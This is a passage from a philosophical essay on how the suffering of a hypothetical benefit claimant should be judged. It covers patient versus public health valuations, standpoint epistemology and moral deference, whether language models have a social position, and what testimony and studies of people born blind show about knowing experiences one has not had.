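The review tentatively concludes that patients' values are more accurate. This seems right about what life with the condition is like. But the value of a cure depends on how the condition compares with full health, and patients who have been ill for years may no longer have a clear sense of what full health is like. The public knows this better. Dolan also raises a question of fairness. Patients who have worked hard to adapt could lose out on treatment to patients who have made less effort, because adapting successfully makes a cure look less valuable.

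Official bodies mostly use the public's ratings rather than patients'. NICE requires values from a representative sample of the UK population, and the Dutch Health Care Institute also uses public preferences. *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* says that most national guidelines use public preferences for the sake of democratic legitimacy. Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency, by contrast, prefers values from people who have the condition. Under NICE's method, patients still report how much pain they are in, and the public's answers then determine how bad that much pain is rated.

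A language model's estimate of how bad Mrs Hallam's pain is would mix the two kinds of rating. Its training text contains healthy people's fears about illness as well as patients' accounts of living with it, and even its makers may not know which influences the answer more. They could adjust the model to match either group, but they would first have to choose between them, as NICE and the Swedish agency did.

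For some decisions, neither rating is the right evidence. If Mrs Hallam's benefit depends on what she can do, her contentment is irrelevant. She may truthfully tell the tribunal that she has a good life and still be unable to stand for more than ten minutes.

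## How social position can give moral knowledge

Mrs Hallam has a painful back and is also a former laundry worker asking a government agency for money. Standpoint theorists think that people low in a social order can learn things about it from their position that those higher up tend to miss. This differs from the claim about pain because much of what Mrs Hallam might learn as a claimant, such as how assessors treat people like her, is easy to put into words.

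### From factory workers to domestic workers

Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, trace standpoint theory to Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels and Georg Lukács, who held that people's place in the economy shapes what they know. A worker who sews forty shirts a day and earns the price of four has good reason to wonder who gets the rest. The factory owner can more comfortably think the wage is fair. In 1923 Lukács described class consciousness as what workers would think if they fully grasped their situation, and he did not suppose that every worker already did.

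Later feminists pointed out that Marx and Engels had ignored the unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare that made factory work possible. In 1983 the political theorist Nancy Hartsock argued that women were better placed than men to see that their role in this arrangement was not natural. Other people punished women who stepped out of the role, which would have been unnecessary if the role were natural. Men could more easily believe that the arrangement was natural, because it suited them.

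The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins argued in 1986 that Black women could see women's oppression more clearly than white women, whose closeness to powerful men could distort their view of their own status. She called Black women "outsiders within". Her best-known example is the domestic worker who raised a white family's children and heard what the parents said at dinner, but knew she would never belong to the family. Collins thought Black women in sociology departments were in a similar position.

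The philosopher Sandra Harding argued for a standard of research she called strong objectivity. Scientists check one another's evidence, but this won't expose an assumption they all share. Harding wanted at least some research to start from the lives of people on the margins, and wanted researchers to examine their own assumptions as critically as their data. A researcher who starts from the life of a woman with a job and a household to run might ask whether her double workload comes from nature or culture. Harding considered this more objective than ordinary science because it subjects more of the researchers' beliefs to criticism.

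### What standpoint theorists claim

*That's Above My Paygrade* (Tilton 2024) separates several claims that readers often confuse. The situated knowledge thesis holds that what people know depends partly on their social position. Few would deny this, since a hospital's porters and accountants know different things about it. The more controversial inversion thesis holds that some people whom society gives less power and credibility are in certain respects better placed to know.

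According to the achievement thesis, a standpoint is a critical understanding of a social order that people have to work to reach. When Mrs Hallam opens her refusal letter, she has a social position and a grievance but not yet a standpoint. She and twenty other claimants might compare their letters, find that assessors counted sitting calmly against most of them, and ask who wrote that rule and how much money it saves. They would then have the beginnings of a standpoint.

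Standpoint theorists do not say that poor people are automatically right about poverty. Tilton calls that view the automatic privilege thesis and notes that it could not explain why some marginalised people accept the ideas that keep them down.

### Where the advantage might come from

Social position can give people moral knowledge by exposing them to evidence. A woman who uses a mobility scooter learns which shops have a step at the door because the step stops her. The philosopher Quill Kukla points out that women see more sexism than men partly because sexist acts happen where women are. Bigots may also hide their views from people who are not their targets, so a man can work beside one for years without noticing. Tilton objects that exposure alone doesn't make marginalisation a special source of knowledge, since a mechanic knows more about cars for the same reason. She adds that marginalised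 people experience friction between what others say about them and what they know of themselves. A woman with two jobs who keeps hearing that women like her live off welfare has evidence that the stereotype is false.

Another source is the need to understand the powerful. A domestic worker has to know when her employer is in a bad mood, but the employer doesn't need to know the worker's moods. Tilton takes from Charles Mills a Black American folk poem whose speaker has one mind for white people to see and another that he knows is really him. Hiding one's mind in this way also makes the employer's evidence unreliable, because people sometimes find it safer to play along with a stereotype, and the employer then thinks experience has confirmed it. Mrs Hallam may have kept still in her interview because she thought the assessor would like her better for it.

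People at the bottom also have less motive to explain a wrong away. An assessor who has refused hundreds of claims because the claimants looked comfortable would find it painful to learn that looking comfortable proves nothing. Mills uses the term "white ignorance" for ignorance of racism that white people have an interest in maintaining. Mrs Hallam has no such reason to defend the agency, but she wants to win, which gives her a motive to believe that it treated her unfairly whether or not it did. Tilton counts self-interest as an incentive to investigate, which seems right, but someone who investigates hard can still be biased about what she finds.

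The last source of moral knowledge is new concepts, which the people who need them may have to develop themselves. Carmita Wood, for example, lacked the term "sexual harassment". Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, notes that women from various walks of life developed this concept together, rather than getting it from professional philosophers. They trusted one another from the start when one of them said that something was wrong.

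Disadvantage can also damage people's knowledge. Rachel Fraser, in an interview with Persuasion, says that academics who work on the subject are acutely aware of the "real epistemic injuries" it causes. Wood's experience helped to show that a concept was missing, but she also lost a benefit claim because of that gap.

### From social facts to moral ones

All of this might give marginalised people better knowledge of how society works, but not of which parts are wrong. A claimant can know that assessors refuse most people whose scans show nothing and still need an argument that it is wrong to refuse them.

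In *Why You Ought to Defer*, Pearlman and Williams (2022) give the example of a restaurant owner who marks an all-gender toilet with a mermaid or an alien. A nonbinary customer tells the owner that such signs are harmful and that this one should be removed. Pearlman and Williams argue that the owner has a duty to defer, though other considerations can override it. The duty applies when a member of a marginalised group speaks about her experience as a member to someone outside the group.

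Pearlman and Williams distinguish two ways the owner might defer to the customer. In epistemic deference, he believes the customer because he trusts the customer's assurance, and he regards the question as settled unless new information turns up. In actional deference, he takes the sign down whether or not he is convinced. They think he may owe the customer actional deference even when he has good reason to withhold epistemic deference.

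On this account, the duty rests partly on the customer's having more relevant non-moral information. The owner presumably already agrees that he should not humiliate his customers, but he doesn't know how it feels to find that the picture representing people like you is usually a joke. The customer need not be better at ethics than the owner, because she can reach her conclusion by applying a moral principle they both accept to facts she knows better.

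Chamberlain makes the stronger claim that marginalised positions can provide a specifically moral advantage. In 2022 he helped teach a philosophy course in an English prison, where a man he calls Nick remarked that nobody had offered him a boiled egg in several years. Nick called this a real injustice, and Chamberlain believed him, though he admits that he still cannot fully explain what the injustice is. He thinks that people outside a marginalised group judge such cases badly because they see a trivial act on its own, while people inside the group feel it on top of many other harms. To a man who has almost no control over his day, the missing egg may be humiliating.

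That explains well how Nick could know better than Chamberlain how much the missing eggs hurt, but it explains less well how he knows that their absence is unjust. Chamberlain suspects that the prison had sensible reasons, such as the difficulty of boiling eggs safely for hundreds of people. If so, whether Nick suffered an injustice depends partly on what the kitchen could manage, and years of eating in the prison may not have taught him much about that.

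On the philosopher David Borman's rival account, everybody is best placed to judge their own interests, so we should defer to anyone whose experience differs from ours, marginalised or not. Chamberlain replies with a case in which men complain that women are unjustly taking their jobs. Both groups know something from experience, but Chamberlain would trust the women, because they know how this change relates to a long history of other injustices. He may well be right here, but such men are likely to deny that women are the more marginalised group, so a rule of trusting the more marginalised group will not settle the argument. Somebody has to establish the history first, and historians of either sex can do that.

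Chamberlain also expects that marginalised people will often be unable to give reasons for their moral judgments. He cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that people condemned certain strange but harmless acts, could not say why, and refused to change their minds. Haidt's finding supports the claim that moral judgment often comes before reasons. But it is weak support for trusting such judgments, because the acts were harmless and the people who condemned them may have been wrong.

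Chamberlain also thinks the duty to defer has exceptions. He borrows Karen Jones's example of Peter, who hates sexism and racism but is bad at spotting them. Peter's female flatmates tell him that three men in the house are sexist and racist, and he ought to believe them. Chamberlain thinks it would be different if the women kept accusing only non-white men of sexism, because Peter knows of the racist stereotype of such men as sexual predators. Peter might then suspend judgment and find out more.

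### Whether outsiders can know as much

Lidal Dror argues that oppressed people usually have an advantage in understanding their oppression, but that this advantage is largely contingent. They tend to have more relevant experience and more reason to think about it, but someone else could in principle gain the same understanding. As Vanello reports, Dror imagines Jane, a white expert on the Black civil rights movement who knows all the descriptive and moral facts about the oppression of Black Americans, but not what it feels like to be a Black woman facing discrimination. Dror argues that Jane understands how American racism operates no less well for lacking this knowledge, because what makes oppression wrong is mostly how people are treated, which she can study.

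Dror's one exception is that people on the receiving end have special access to whether a particular experience is hurtful. He thinks it matters here that somebody was hurt, and perhaps how much, but not exactly what the hurt feels like. Vanello replies that this would make victims of wrongdoing mere detectors, like smoke alarms, and would leave out what they come to understand by fitting the wrong into their own lives.

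Vanello compares Holocaust survivors with historians of the Holocaust. Historians can explain how European antisemitism led to the camps, but we would not accept their explanation as a substitute for a survivor's testimony, because part of the evil was how it affected survivors for the rest of their lives. The comparison is persuasive about that part of the wrong. Vanello does not claim that victims are better judges overall, and accepts that others can learn to justify beliefs about oppression and recognise it in new places. The objection therefore leaves most of what Dror attributes to Jane intact.

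An advantage in knowledge can be large even if it is contingent. A plumber's knowledge of drains is contingent, for example, and most people still do well to rely on it. Social position can also be useful evidence when a listener knows little else about the speaker. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* suggests that social position could serve as a proxy for things the listener cannot observe, such as how much relevant experience the speaker has.

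Some standpoint theorists do set firmer limits. Sharon Crasnow writes that marginalisation is necessary, though not sufficient, for the advantage, and Collins describes the Black feminist angle of vision as "unavailable to others". Tilton shows how a bleak conclusion follows if we add a second premise:

1. Only people in a marginalised position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
2. People without that standpoint face strong limits on what they can know about the oppression in question.
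3. So people outside the position face strong limits on what they can know about it.

Tilton rejects the first premise, as Harding did, and her best evidence comes from two white feminists of the 1970s. In a 1975 book, Susan Brownmiller argued that rape was a means of social control, but, as Angela Davis pointed out, she relied on the racist myth that Black men are especially prone to it. Gerda Lerner had already attacked that myth in 1972 and explained how it harmed Black women as well, so being white did not make Brownmiller's mistake inevitable. The example also supports the inversion thesis, since Lerner wrote that Black women had seen the connection very clearly and were early opponents of lynching.

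Tilton also thinks that the bleak conclusion gives privileged people an excuse. If men cannot understand what women put up with, nobody can blame them for not trying. The philosopher Kate Manne said she wrote mainly about misogyny towards straight white women because, given her own position, she would inevitably get misogyny towards other women wrong. Tilton replies that such writers can read what marginalised people have written, talk to them, and question the stereotypes they grew up with, and that even a little of this helps.

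Mariana Ortega describes white feminists who read, cite and sincerely admire women of colour but still misunderstand them, which suggests that such understanding is not easy to gain. Ortega recommends spending time with the people concerned and sharing their activities. Tilton agrees that conversation lets people test their ideas in a way that reading does not, but denies that they need to see the world as someone else does. She holds that a standpoint is an understanding of how a social order works, and that women, for example, do not all see that order the same way.

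### Whom to believe, and how far

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Black philosopher, objects to how people apply these ideas. Tilton and Toole retell his story of Helen, a journalist who is not Black. She offered him an article she had been planning because she had "no idea what it is like to be Black". Táíwò was already a philosophy professor. He worries that deferring to whoever is in the room benefits the members of a group who were advantaged enough to get in, while nobody asks who is still outside. In a 2022 Jacobin interview, *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, he adds that such deference damages solidarity.

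A benefits agency that wanted a claimant on its advisory board might well choose a retired solicitor with back trouble, who can read policy papers and travel to meetings. It would be much less likely to find Mrs Hallam, and by Táíwò's argument it cannot assume that the solicitor speaks for her. The board may still benefit from including the solicitor. *Credibility and the Standpoint Expectation* (Flanigan, 2022) criticises appeals to social position but grants that including members of disadvantaged groups may improve on a less diverse group of experts.

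Members of a group also disagree, and a listener cannot defer to all of them. Flanigan imagines a mother who wants politicians to spend less time on nursery subsidies and more on making it affordable for women to stay at home. Many feminists would disagree with her. A listener might suspect that she has adapted her wishes to what society expects of women, but he cannot tell from what she says whether she has. He will also be tempted to suspect it mainly of women he disagrees with. The achievement thesis makes this temptation worse, because he can use it to say that she has not yet achieved a standpoint. Tilton concedes that it is hard to judge who has achieved one and leaves the question open.

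Flanigan mainly objects to the expectation that speakers will announce their social position and that listeners will adjust their trust accordingly. She compares a shop worker who describes living on the minimum wage with an economist who explains how raising it would affect employment. Each has a credential relevant to their subject. If the shop worker instead claims that raising the wage will not cause unemployment, her experience is no longer a relevant credential. She might still be right, since economists disagree about this.

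The practice also has drawbacks for speakers. People who would rather keep their history private lose credibility if they do, and others have a reason to exaggerate. Flanigan's example of exaggeration is the rapper the Notorious B.I.G., who described a childhood so poor that he went without Christmas. His mother later told a reporter that he had never gone without it. Listeners can also use social position against marginalised speakers. The Black writer John McWhorter expected white readers to listen to his criticisms of anti-racism because he is Black, and other people to dismiss him as self-hating for the same reason.

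Flanigan says she knows of no general evidence that oppression makes people more reliable. Most standpoint theorists never claimed that it did, and Flanigan accepts that people can learn from the experiences of the oppressed. Her objection is strongest when someone judges a claim by the speaker's social position even though the evidence for the claim is available.

Tilton and Toole recommend giving special weight to marginalised people's testimony without deferring to it. They argue that a restaurant owner who takes down the alien sign on trust will not know why it was harmful, so he cannot explain the decision to others or spot a similar mistake later. When a customer's claim surprises him, they think he should try to find out why the customer believes it. *Moral Testimony under Oppression* (2017) goes further and argues that someone who is unsure and thinks another person is more reliable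 has a moral duty not to defer.

Pearlman and Williams fairly reply that demanding reasons every time unfairly burdens people who already have plenty to deal with. Chamberlain proposes that philosophers start by trusting what marginalised people tell them and then examine it with them over a long period. The owner could act on both suggestions by taking down the sign that evening and reading about the subject afterwards.

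A judge has less freedom to act before asking questions, but asking them is part of the job. If Mrs Hallam says that claimants learn not to wince in front of assessors, Judge Brandt can give this more weight than his own impression of the interview. He can also ask her how they learn this, and ask the agency for its notes on other claimants who sat still.

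## Whether a language model has a standpoint

Judge Adair, Judge Brandt and Mrs Hallam each have a place in society, and a standpoint theorist can say what that place makes easier or harder to see. The language model's place is less clear. Some people say it has none, because it has no class, sex or nationality. Others say it has every place, because people in all sorts of positions wrote its training text. Recent critics say it has a particular place, given to it by its makers and users.

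### The claim to neutrality

*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the first answer to the companies that sell language models, which present their products as even-handed tools with no positions of their own, apart from some bias that further work can reduce. The models' output tends to describe them the same way. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) put political questions to seven models and asked for explanations in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, and Meta AI's reply included "I don't identify as liberal or conservative".

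In their choices, all seven models ranked care and fairness above loyalty and authority, which is closer to liberals' ranking than to conservatives'. On average across twelve scales of political ideology, six of the seven gave more liberal answers than they predicted a typical American would give. The exception, Google's Gemini, showed no measurable lean.

A defender of neutrality could reply that the answers follow the evidence, and that the evidence sometimes favours liberals. That might explain an answer about global warming, but not why care should come before loyalty, since no survey or experiment shows which matters more.

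### The view from everywhere

In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) accepts that models are not neutral but thinks their unusual position might still help them to be fair. John Rawls hoped people could reach impartiality by setting aside their identities behind a veil of ignorance, but a rich man who tries to forget who he is still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. Neuman suggests that a model might reach impartiality by combining many identities instead. It contains "representations of many social identities without personally inhabiting any one of them", and so may come close to a moral standpoint that no individual can have. In Mrs Hallam's appeal, such a judge would draw on something of the claimant's view, the assessor's and the taxpayer's.

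Neuman offers this as a hypothesis and describes four ways a model could come to sound impartial. It might actually apply principles that ignore identity and protect whoever is worst off, average the opinions in its training text, or reproduce the outlook of the educated, English-speaking professionals who wrote much of that text. Post-training might also have rewarded it for talking about fairness and inclusion. Any of these could produce the same warm paragraph about Mrs Hallam's dignity, so he wants to test what a model decides when the details of a case change.

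In one proposed test, researchers would describe an imaginary society made up of three invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, giving each group's size, income, health and exposure to risk. They would then attach familiar labels, such as Black and white or Christian and Muslim. If the model's decisions changed while the facts stayed the same, it would be reacting to the labels. In another test, the group that used to dominate a society would now be its poorest. A model that responds to disadvantage should protect that group, even though its training text usually portrays such groups as oppressors.

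In his abstract, Neuman promises data comparing humans with models before and after post-training, but he reports no results in the paper. The 2025 study by Neuman and colleagues does have results that bear on his fourth explanation. They gave the twelve scales to two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, one from before post-training and one from after. The later version scored 11% more liberal on average. On a scale about sexism, the earlier version strongly agreed with every statement, including "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men", and the later version disagreed with every one.

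The evidence that post-training supplies the liberal outlook is weaker than it looks, because most of the difference comes from the sexism scale. Without that scale, the average difference falls to about 3%. The earlier version also got the most liberal score possible on one scale and close to the maximum for right-wing authoritarianism on another, so its answers may not have expressed any outlook.

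Neuman acknowledges that training text is an imperfect sample of humanity. Affluent and well-connected people write and preserve more documents than others do, and marginalised groups are often described by outsiders. A minority view with extensive scholarship behind it may influence a model more than a common view that few people have put into words. Developers could add first-person testimony or non-Western political thought. They would then have to decide whether to weight voices by numbers, expertise, vulnerability or past exclusion, and he thinks none of these choices is neutral.

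He would therefore use a model only as an adviser and let the people it describes correct the description. A government that consulted a simulation of disabled claimants instead of the claimants themselves would be guilty of what he calls "technocratic ventriloquism".

### The god trick

The reply to Neuman draws on feminist writing about science. In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Haraway called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". She objected to it partly because nobody can hold an observer responsible without knowing where the observer stands. She thought relativists play the same trick when they claim to be everywhere equally. Her argument also covers instruments. A spy satellite and an insect's eye each show the world in a specific and partial way, so a machine doesn't need a body like ours to have a position.

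Murray-Rust and colleagues apply this to language models, arguing that what Neuman calls everywhere is "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". Even if the world's texts contained every human position, a particular company would still sample them, particular raters would judge the model's answers, and a particular customer would write its instructions.

They prefer to speak of a model's positionality, the position from which its output comes, because "bias" means departure from some standard and writers often don't say which one. They cite Ghosh and Wilson's review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of the term. In one of their examples, a website requires real names. Whoever writes the rule has to decide what counts as a real name, and there is no unbiased rule to compare that decision with.

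Neuman had already conceded that the training text is uneven and that correcting it involves political choices. The two papers differ more over what his tests could establish. A model that rejected every claimant whose scans show nothing, whatever their race, sex or income, would pass the test with the Orins and Belans because it would treat the groups alike. But its decisions would still depend on a view of what counts as evidence of pain, and Mrs Hallam would lose her appeal.

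But we can't judge how badly a model's text misleads just from knowing that it comes from particular people in particular places. Pollsters also question only some people, and they can correct for some of what they miss.

Murray-Rust and colleagues question their own use of positionality, since marginalised people developed the idea for themselves and it may be wrong to apply it to corporate machinery. They answer that they use it to criticise systems that people believe too readily, and that they don't take a model to be a person or an accountable speaker.

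### One question through the layers

On this account, a model's position builds up in layers. One example is the question of whether sitting calmly through an interview should count against a person's claim of severe pain.

People may have discussed it in patients' forums, agency manuals, medical journals and newspaper stories about benefit cheats. Developers include only some of this text in a training corpus. Murray-Rust and colleagues recount that the makers of one corpus, C4, tried to filter out harmful text but also removed African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. A careless filter could likewise remove a forum post because its author swore about her back, but keep the agency's manual. Some corpora have a deliberate position, such as the text governed by the Māori community that the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media uses to train its language models.

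In post-training, raters will push the model towards accepting the claimant's account if they prefer such answers, or towards describing calm behaviour as one factor among several if they prefer caution. A company may also publish the values it is aiming for, as Anthropic does, but models commonly depart from them.

The agency that deploys the model can then add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually don't see. The agency might use it to tell the model to give little weight to symptoms without medical findings, which could determine the outcome of Mrs Hallam's appeal before anybody has opened her file.

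The application around the model adds its own position through the documents it retrieves and how it presents the answer. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Bućan and colleagues, in which the framing around a political questionnaire explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers. The conversation is the last layer, since a clerk who types "the claimant showed no distress" may get a different answer from one who types "she kept still for forty minutes".

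A model's lower layers sometimes affect its answers despite the upper ones, as when it keeps its usual opinions after a user has told it to play somebody else. This makes it hard to know who is to blame for a bad answer. If the system prompt caused it, Mrs Hallam could ask the agency to change the prompt, provided she knew what it said, but she could do very little about the training corpus.

### Whose opinions the models match

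Researchers have tried to find a model's position by comparing its answers with people's. In 2023 Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues did this with public opinion data, in a test called OpinionsQA. Neuman reports that the models' answers were closer to the views of some demographic groups than of others. Another early project, NLPositionality, had people from diverse groups relabel existing datasets and checked whose labels matched the originals.

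Those models are long out of date, but later ones also match some populations better than others. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the answers of eight models were closer to opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile than to opinion in Myanmar and Egypt. Asking the questions in the language of the country concerned brought the answers closer to those of the language's speakers in over 82% of 240 cases. A model's position therefore depends partly on the language of the question.

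*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a model has the view from everywhere, and that users could get the Egyptian view just by asking for it properly. Six models, including GPT-6 Sol, answered eight survey questions in the roles of 640 invented people who differed in sex, age, education and region. The researchers checked whether differences between groups ran in the same direction as in a survey of real people, for example whether the older group was keener on a policy than the younger one. Out of 110 comparisons, the models got between 29 and 51 right, fewer than half in every case.

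Neuman distinguishes copying a group's vocabulary, copying its average opinions, and reproducing how its members weigh one thing against another and disagree among themselves. He thinks only the last would make a simulated claimant worth taking seriously. The six models had trouble copying average opinions.

### Study without struggle

A model whose opinions perfectly matched those of claimants would still not have their standpoint, because a standpoint has to be achieved, and some claimants haven't achieved it either. Tilton holds that people outside a marginalised group can achieve its standpoint. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) agrees, provided that the outsider reflects on the group's circumstances, gains experience of resisting its oppression, and takes part in inquiry with its members. A rich man could perhaps meet these conditions by working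 for some years on a claimants' committee, but a language model fresh from training has only processed text.

Still, the same paper describes a standpoint as a set of resources, such as concepts, habits of attention and skills of recognition. One of its examples is noticing that "Strong Black Woman" can be a harmful stereotype even though it sounds like praise. People can pass much of this on. A law student can learn the concept of sexual harassment in an afternoon and apply it to a case that nobody has described before. A model's training text contains what many such groups worked out, probably more of it than any one outsider could read. Given twenty refusal letters, the model might well detect that assessors counted calmness against most of the claimants. If it can do this reliably, it seems arbitrary to say it lacks the skill because it never sat on a committee.

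The case against a language model having a standpoint is that struggle produces evidence that reading does not. Claimants who object to a rule find out who defends it, which excuse the agency gives first and what it will give up to keep the rule. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe human judgment as part of a loop in which the world, other people and institutions keep pushing back. Training text records only how agencies pushed back in past disputes that somebody wrote down.

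The law student's task was also easier because groups of women had already worked out the concept. A model trained on everything printed before then would have had plenty of text about women leaving jobs for personal reasons, but no name for what some of them were leaving. It might have connected the cases, but success with a concept already in the textbooks is poor evidence that it would have. Mrs Hallam's complaint about the agency may likewise concern something that has no name yet.

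Haraway can be quoted on either side of this question. She denies that belonging to an oppressed group is enough for seeing well, and says that "critical positioning", not identity, produces knowledge. But she also says that seeing from below is not easily learned, and that people are accountable for the vantage points they move to. The rich man on the committee has to answer to the other members when he gets something wrong, whereas a model can write in a claimant's voice in one conversation and the agency's in the next without having to answer to anyone.

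Some of this could change if people used models differently. A system that filed appeals, recorded which arguments the agency rejected and took corrections from claimants would learn from the evidence that reading leaves out. It is more doubtful that the system would be resisting anything, since the agency could use the same system to prepare its replies.

It may also be a mistake to look for the standpoint inside the model. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, argues that the worth of a model's output as knowledge depends on how people and institutions take it up, and is not settled by what happens inside the model. If Mrs Hallam and the other claimants had a model sort their letters, then argued over what it found and took the result to the agency, they could achieve a standpoint with its help without having to decide whether the model had one too.

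## Learning about suffering from other people's words

Judge Brandt cannot live through six years of back pain before hearing Mrs Hallam's appeal, but he can listen to her and read what other people with bad backs have written. The language model has the same two sources. It has read far more of these accounts than he has, but it has never had back pain. How well either could judge her case depends partly on how much of an experience words can convey.

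### Grades of knowing what something is like

Lewis thought nobody could learn what a new experience is like from a description, however thorough. Yet people keep trying to teach one another this way. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, gives the example of Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam veteran who wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people who might enlist and politicians who might send them to fight. He also uses the example of the philosopher Nancy Sherman, who has never been to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans. It would be odd to say she knows no more about what war is like than someone who has never thought about it.

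Cath's solution is that this knowledge comes in grades. Someone has gold-standard knowledge of what war is like if her idea of the feeling comes from attending to her own experience of war. Silver-standard knowledge draws on other experiences that resemble war in relevant ways. An ambulance officer who has dealt with badly injured, shocked and sometimes violent people could read Marlantes and learn which parts of war feel like parts of her job. Bronze-standard knowledge is knowing truths about how war feels without drawing on either kind of experience. Words alone can give a reader bronze-standard knowledge but not gold, and they can help her reach silver because she can use them to work out which of her own memories are relevant.

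Judge Adair has gold-standard knowledge of chronic pain, and Judge Brandt can reach silver-standard knowledge from his week of backache. If the language model feels nothing, it has bronze-standard knowledge at most. In later work, Cath suggests a platinum standard for people having the experience at the time, which only Mrs Hallam meets.

A judge with a higher grade of knowledge isn't necessarily better informed. Cath points out that people can have more or less bronze knowledge. One student of war may have read only about guilt and shame, while another has also read about comradeship and the elation some soldiers feel in combat. The model may have read about hundreds of kinds of back pain, while Adair has had one. An outsider can also be better at imagining an experience than someone who has had it. For example, a man who cannot form mental images may have been in a room many times and still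 picture it less well than someone who has only seen a photograph of it.

Silver may have limits too. Some philosophers think that the simplest sensations, such as seeing red, share no parts with other experiences, so no other experience helps a person imagine them. If pain includes a sensation that simple, somebody who had never felt pain would have no experience from which to imagine it. But six years of back pain also means broken sleep, cancelled plans and worry about money, and most people have had some of each. The claim that outsiders cannot know what Mrs Hallam's pain is like is much more plausible for the sensation itself than for its effects on the rest of her life.

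Whether a lower grade of knowledge is good enough depends on what it is used for. L. A. Paul argues that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by considering what it would be like, because without the experience they can't estimate its value even roughly. Cath replies that a rough estimate may not require gold-grade knowledge, since people can sometimes base it on the value of similar experiences they have had. This reply helps Brandt, but not a machine that has had no experiences and must rely on what patients report and choose.

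Some people find it arrogant to claim any knowledge of an experience one has not had. Cath agrees that it would be absurd to think reading could make someone a veteran, but says that claiming partial knowledge does not imply this. However, "I know what it's like", said without qualification, usually suggests that the speaker has been through it, so Mrs Hallam would have good reason to object if a language model's decision letter opened with those words.

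### Taking a moral claim on someone's word

Mrs Hallam might also tell the judge that the agency wronged her. Faulkner (2021), in *Communicating your point of view*, notes that philosophers have also long argued about limits on this kind of testimony. Chamberlain explains that pessimists find something troubling about adults who take moral beliefs from others on trust, while optimists see no difference in principle between that and believing someone about a non-moral matter, such as the time of a train.

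One reason for pessimism is that it is hard to know whom to trust. Sarah McGrath argues that people who lack some piece of moral knowledge will find it extremely difficult to tell who has it. We can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, but we have no comparable way to check somebody's view of what the agency owes its claimants.

Alison Hills has a different worry, which applies even if the speaker is reliable. Someone who believes a moral claim on trust may know that it is true without understanding why. Hills thinks this matters because an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the right reasons, which requires understanding. Someone who understands, in her sense, can reason to the verdict, explain it, and do the same in similar cases. If Brandt merely took Mrs Hallam's word that it is wrong to refuse people for sitting still, he might not notice the same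 mistake when the agency refuses someone for smiling in a holiday photograph.

Hills accepts that knowing something without understanding it is better than neither knowing nor understanding it. Chamberlain adds that trust can come first and understanding later. Peter, who was bad at spotting sexism, is more likely to eventually understand what his flatmates saw if he believes them. Testimony can also prompt a listener to work out the answer himself, which Hills calls propagation. His belief then no longer rests on the speaker's word.

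People can gain this understanding without having felt the harm themselves, so Brandt can make up for what he took on trust by reasoning about it. Reasoning won't, however, turn bronze-standard knowledge of pain into gold-standard knowledge. Researchers could also test a language model for much of this ability by giving it new cases, though good answers wouldn't solve the facsimile problem or settle whether a model can act for a reason at all.

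### What people born blind know about colour

Philosophers since John Locke have argued about whether someone born blind could understand colour. Blindness from birth offers the nearest thing to an experiment on what words can teach about an experience someone has never had. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 people blind from birth, 20 sighted people in person and 35 more online. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour.

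For every pair of animals, such as the swan and the sheep, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put the two in the same pile. The correlation between the blind and sighted groups' figures, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put the polar bear, the sheep and the swan together in a white pile, but blind people made no such piles.

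The blind participants had learned a good deal about how animals look. Fifteen of the 20 judged elephants bigger than rhinos, as did 19 of the 20 sighted participants. But they often lacked finer details. Only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows in size, and 30% of blind participants thought elephants had fur. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, a 2025 study of gestures and word descriptions, similarly found that the two groups share substantial knowledge but differ in detail, most of all about animals.

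The result for colour was surprising because colour was the easiest of the three features to put into words. Sighted people labelled their colour piles in a word or two and mostly used the same words, while their descriptions of shape were long and varied. If blind people learned by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that they mainly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the odd shape, most sighted people picked the parrot, while most blind people picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most sighted participants said skin.

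Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) objected in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for colours used to describe the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the most frequent colour was not the typical one, as with "white elephant". Only a quarter of all mentions gave the typical colour. People seldom say that an elephant is grey, so blind people may still have learned from descriptions, but misleading ones. Ostarek and colleagues add that knowledge of animal kinds probably comes from language too, so the two ways of learning are hard to separate.

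People who write about illness may leave out what seems too obvious to mention. A patient is more likely to post about the night she went to hospital than about an ordinary afternoon she spent lying on the floor because the chair hurt. A reader who relied on such posts could learn a lot about crises but little about the everyday difficulties that disability benefits are mostly meant to help with.

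People can also know a fact and not use it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. A judge might likewise know that people in severe pain often look calm, but not consider this when reading the assessor's note about Mrs Hallam's calm face.

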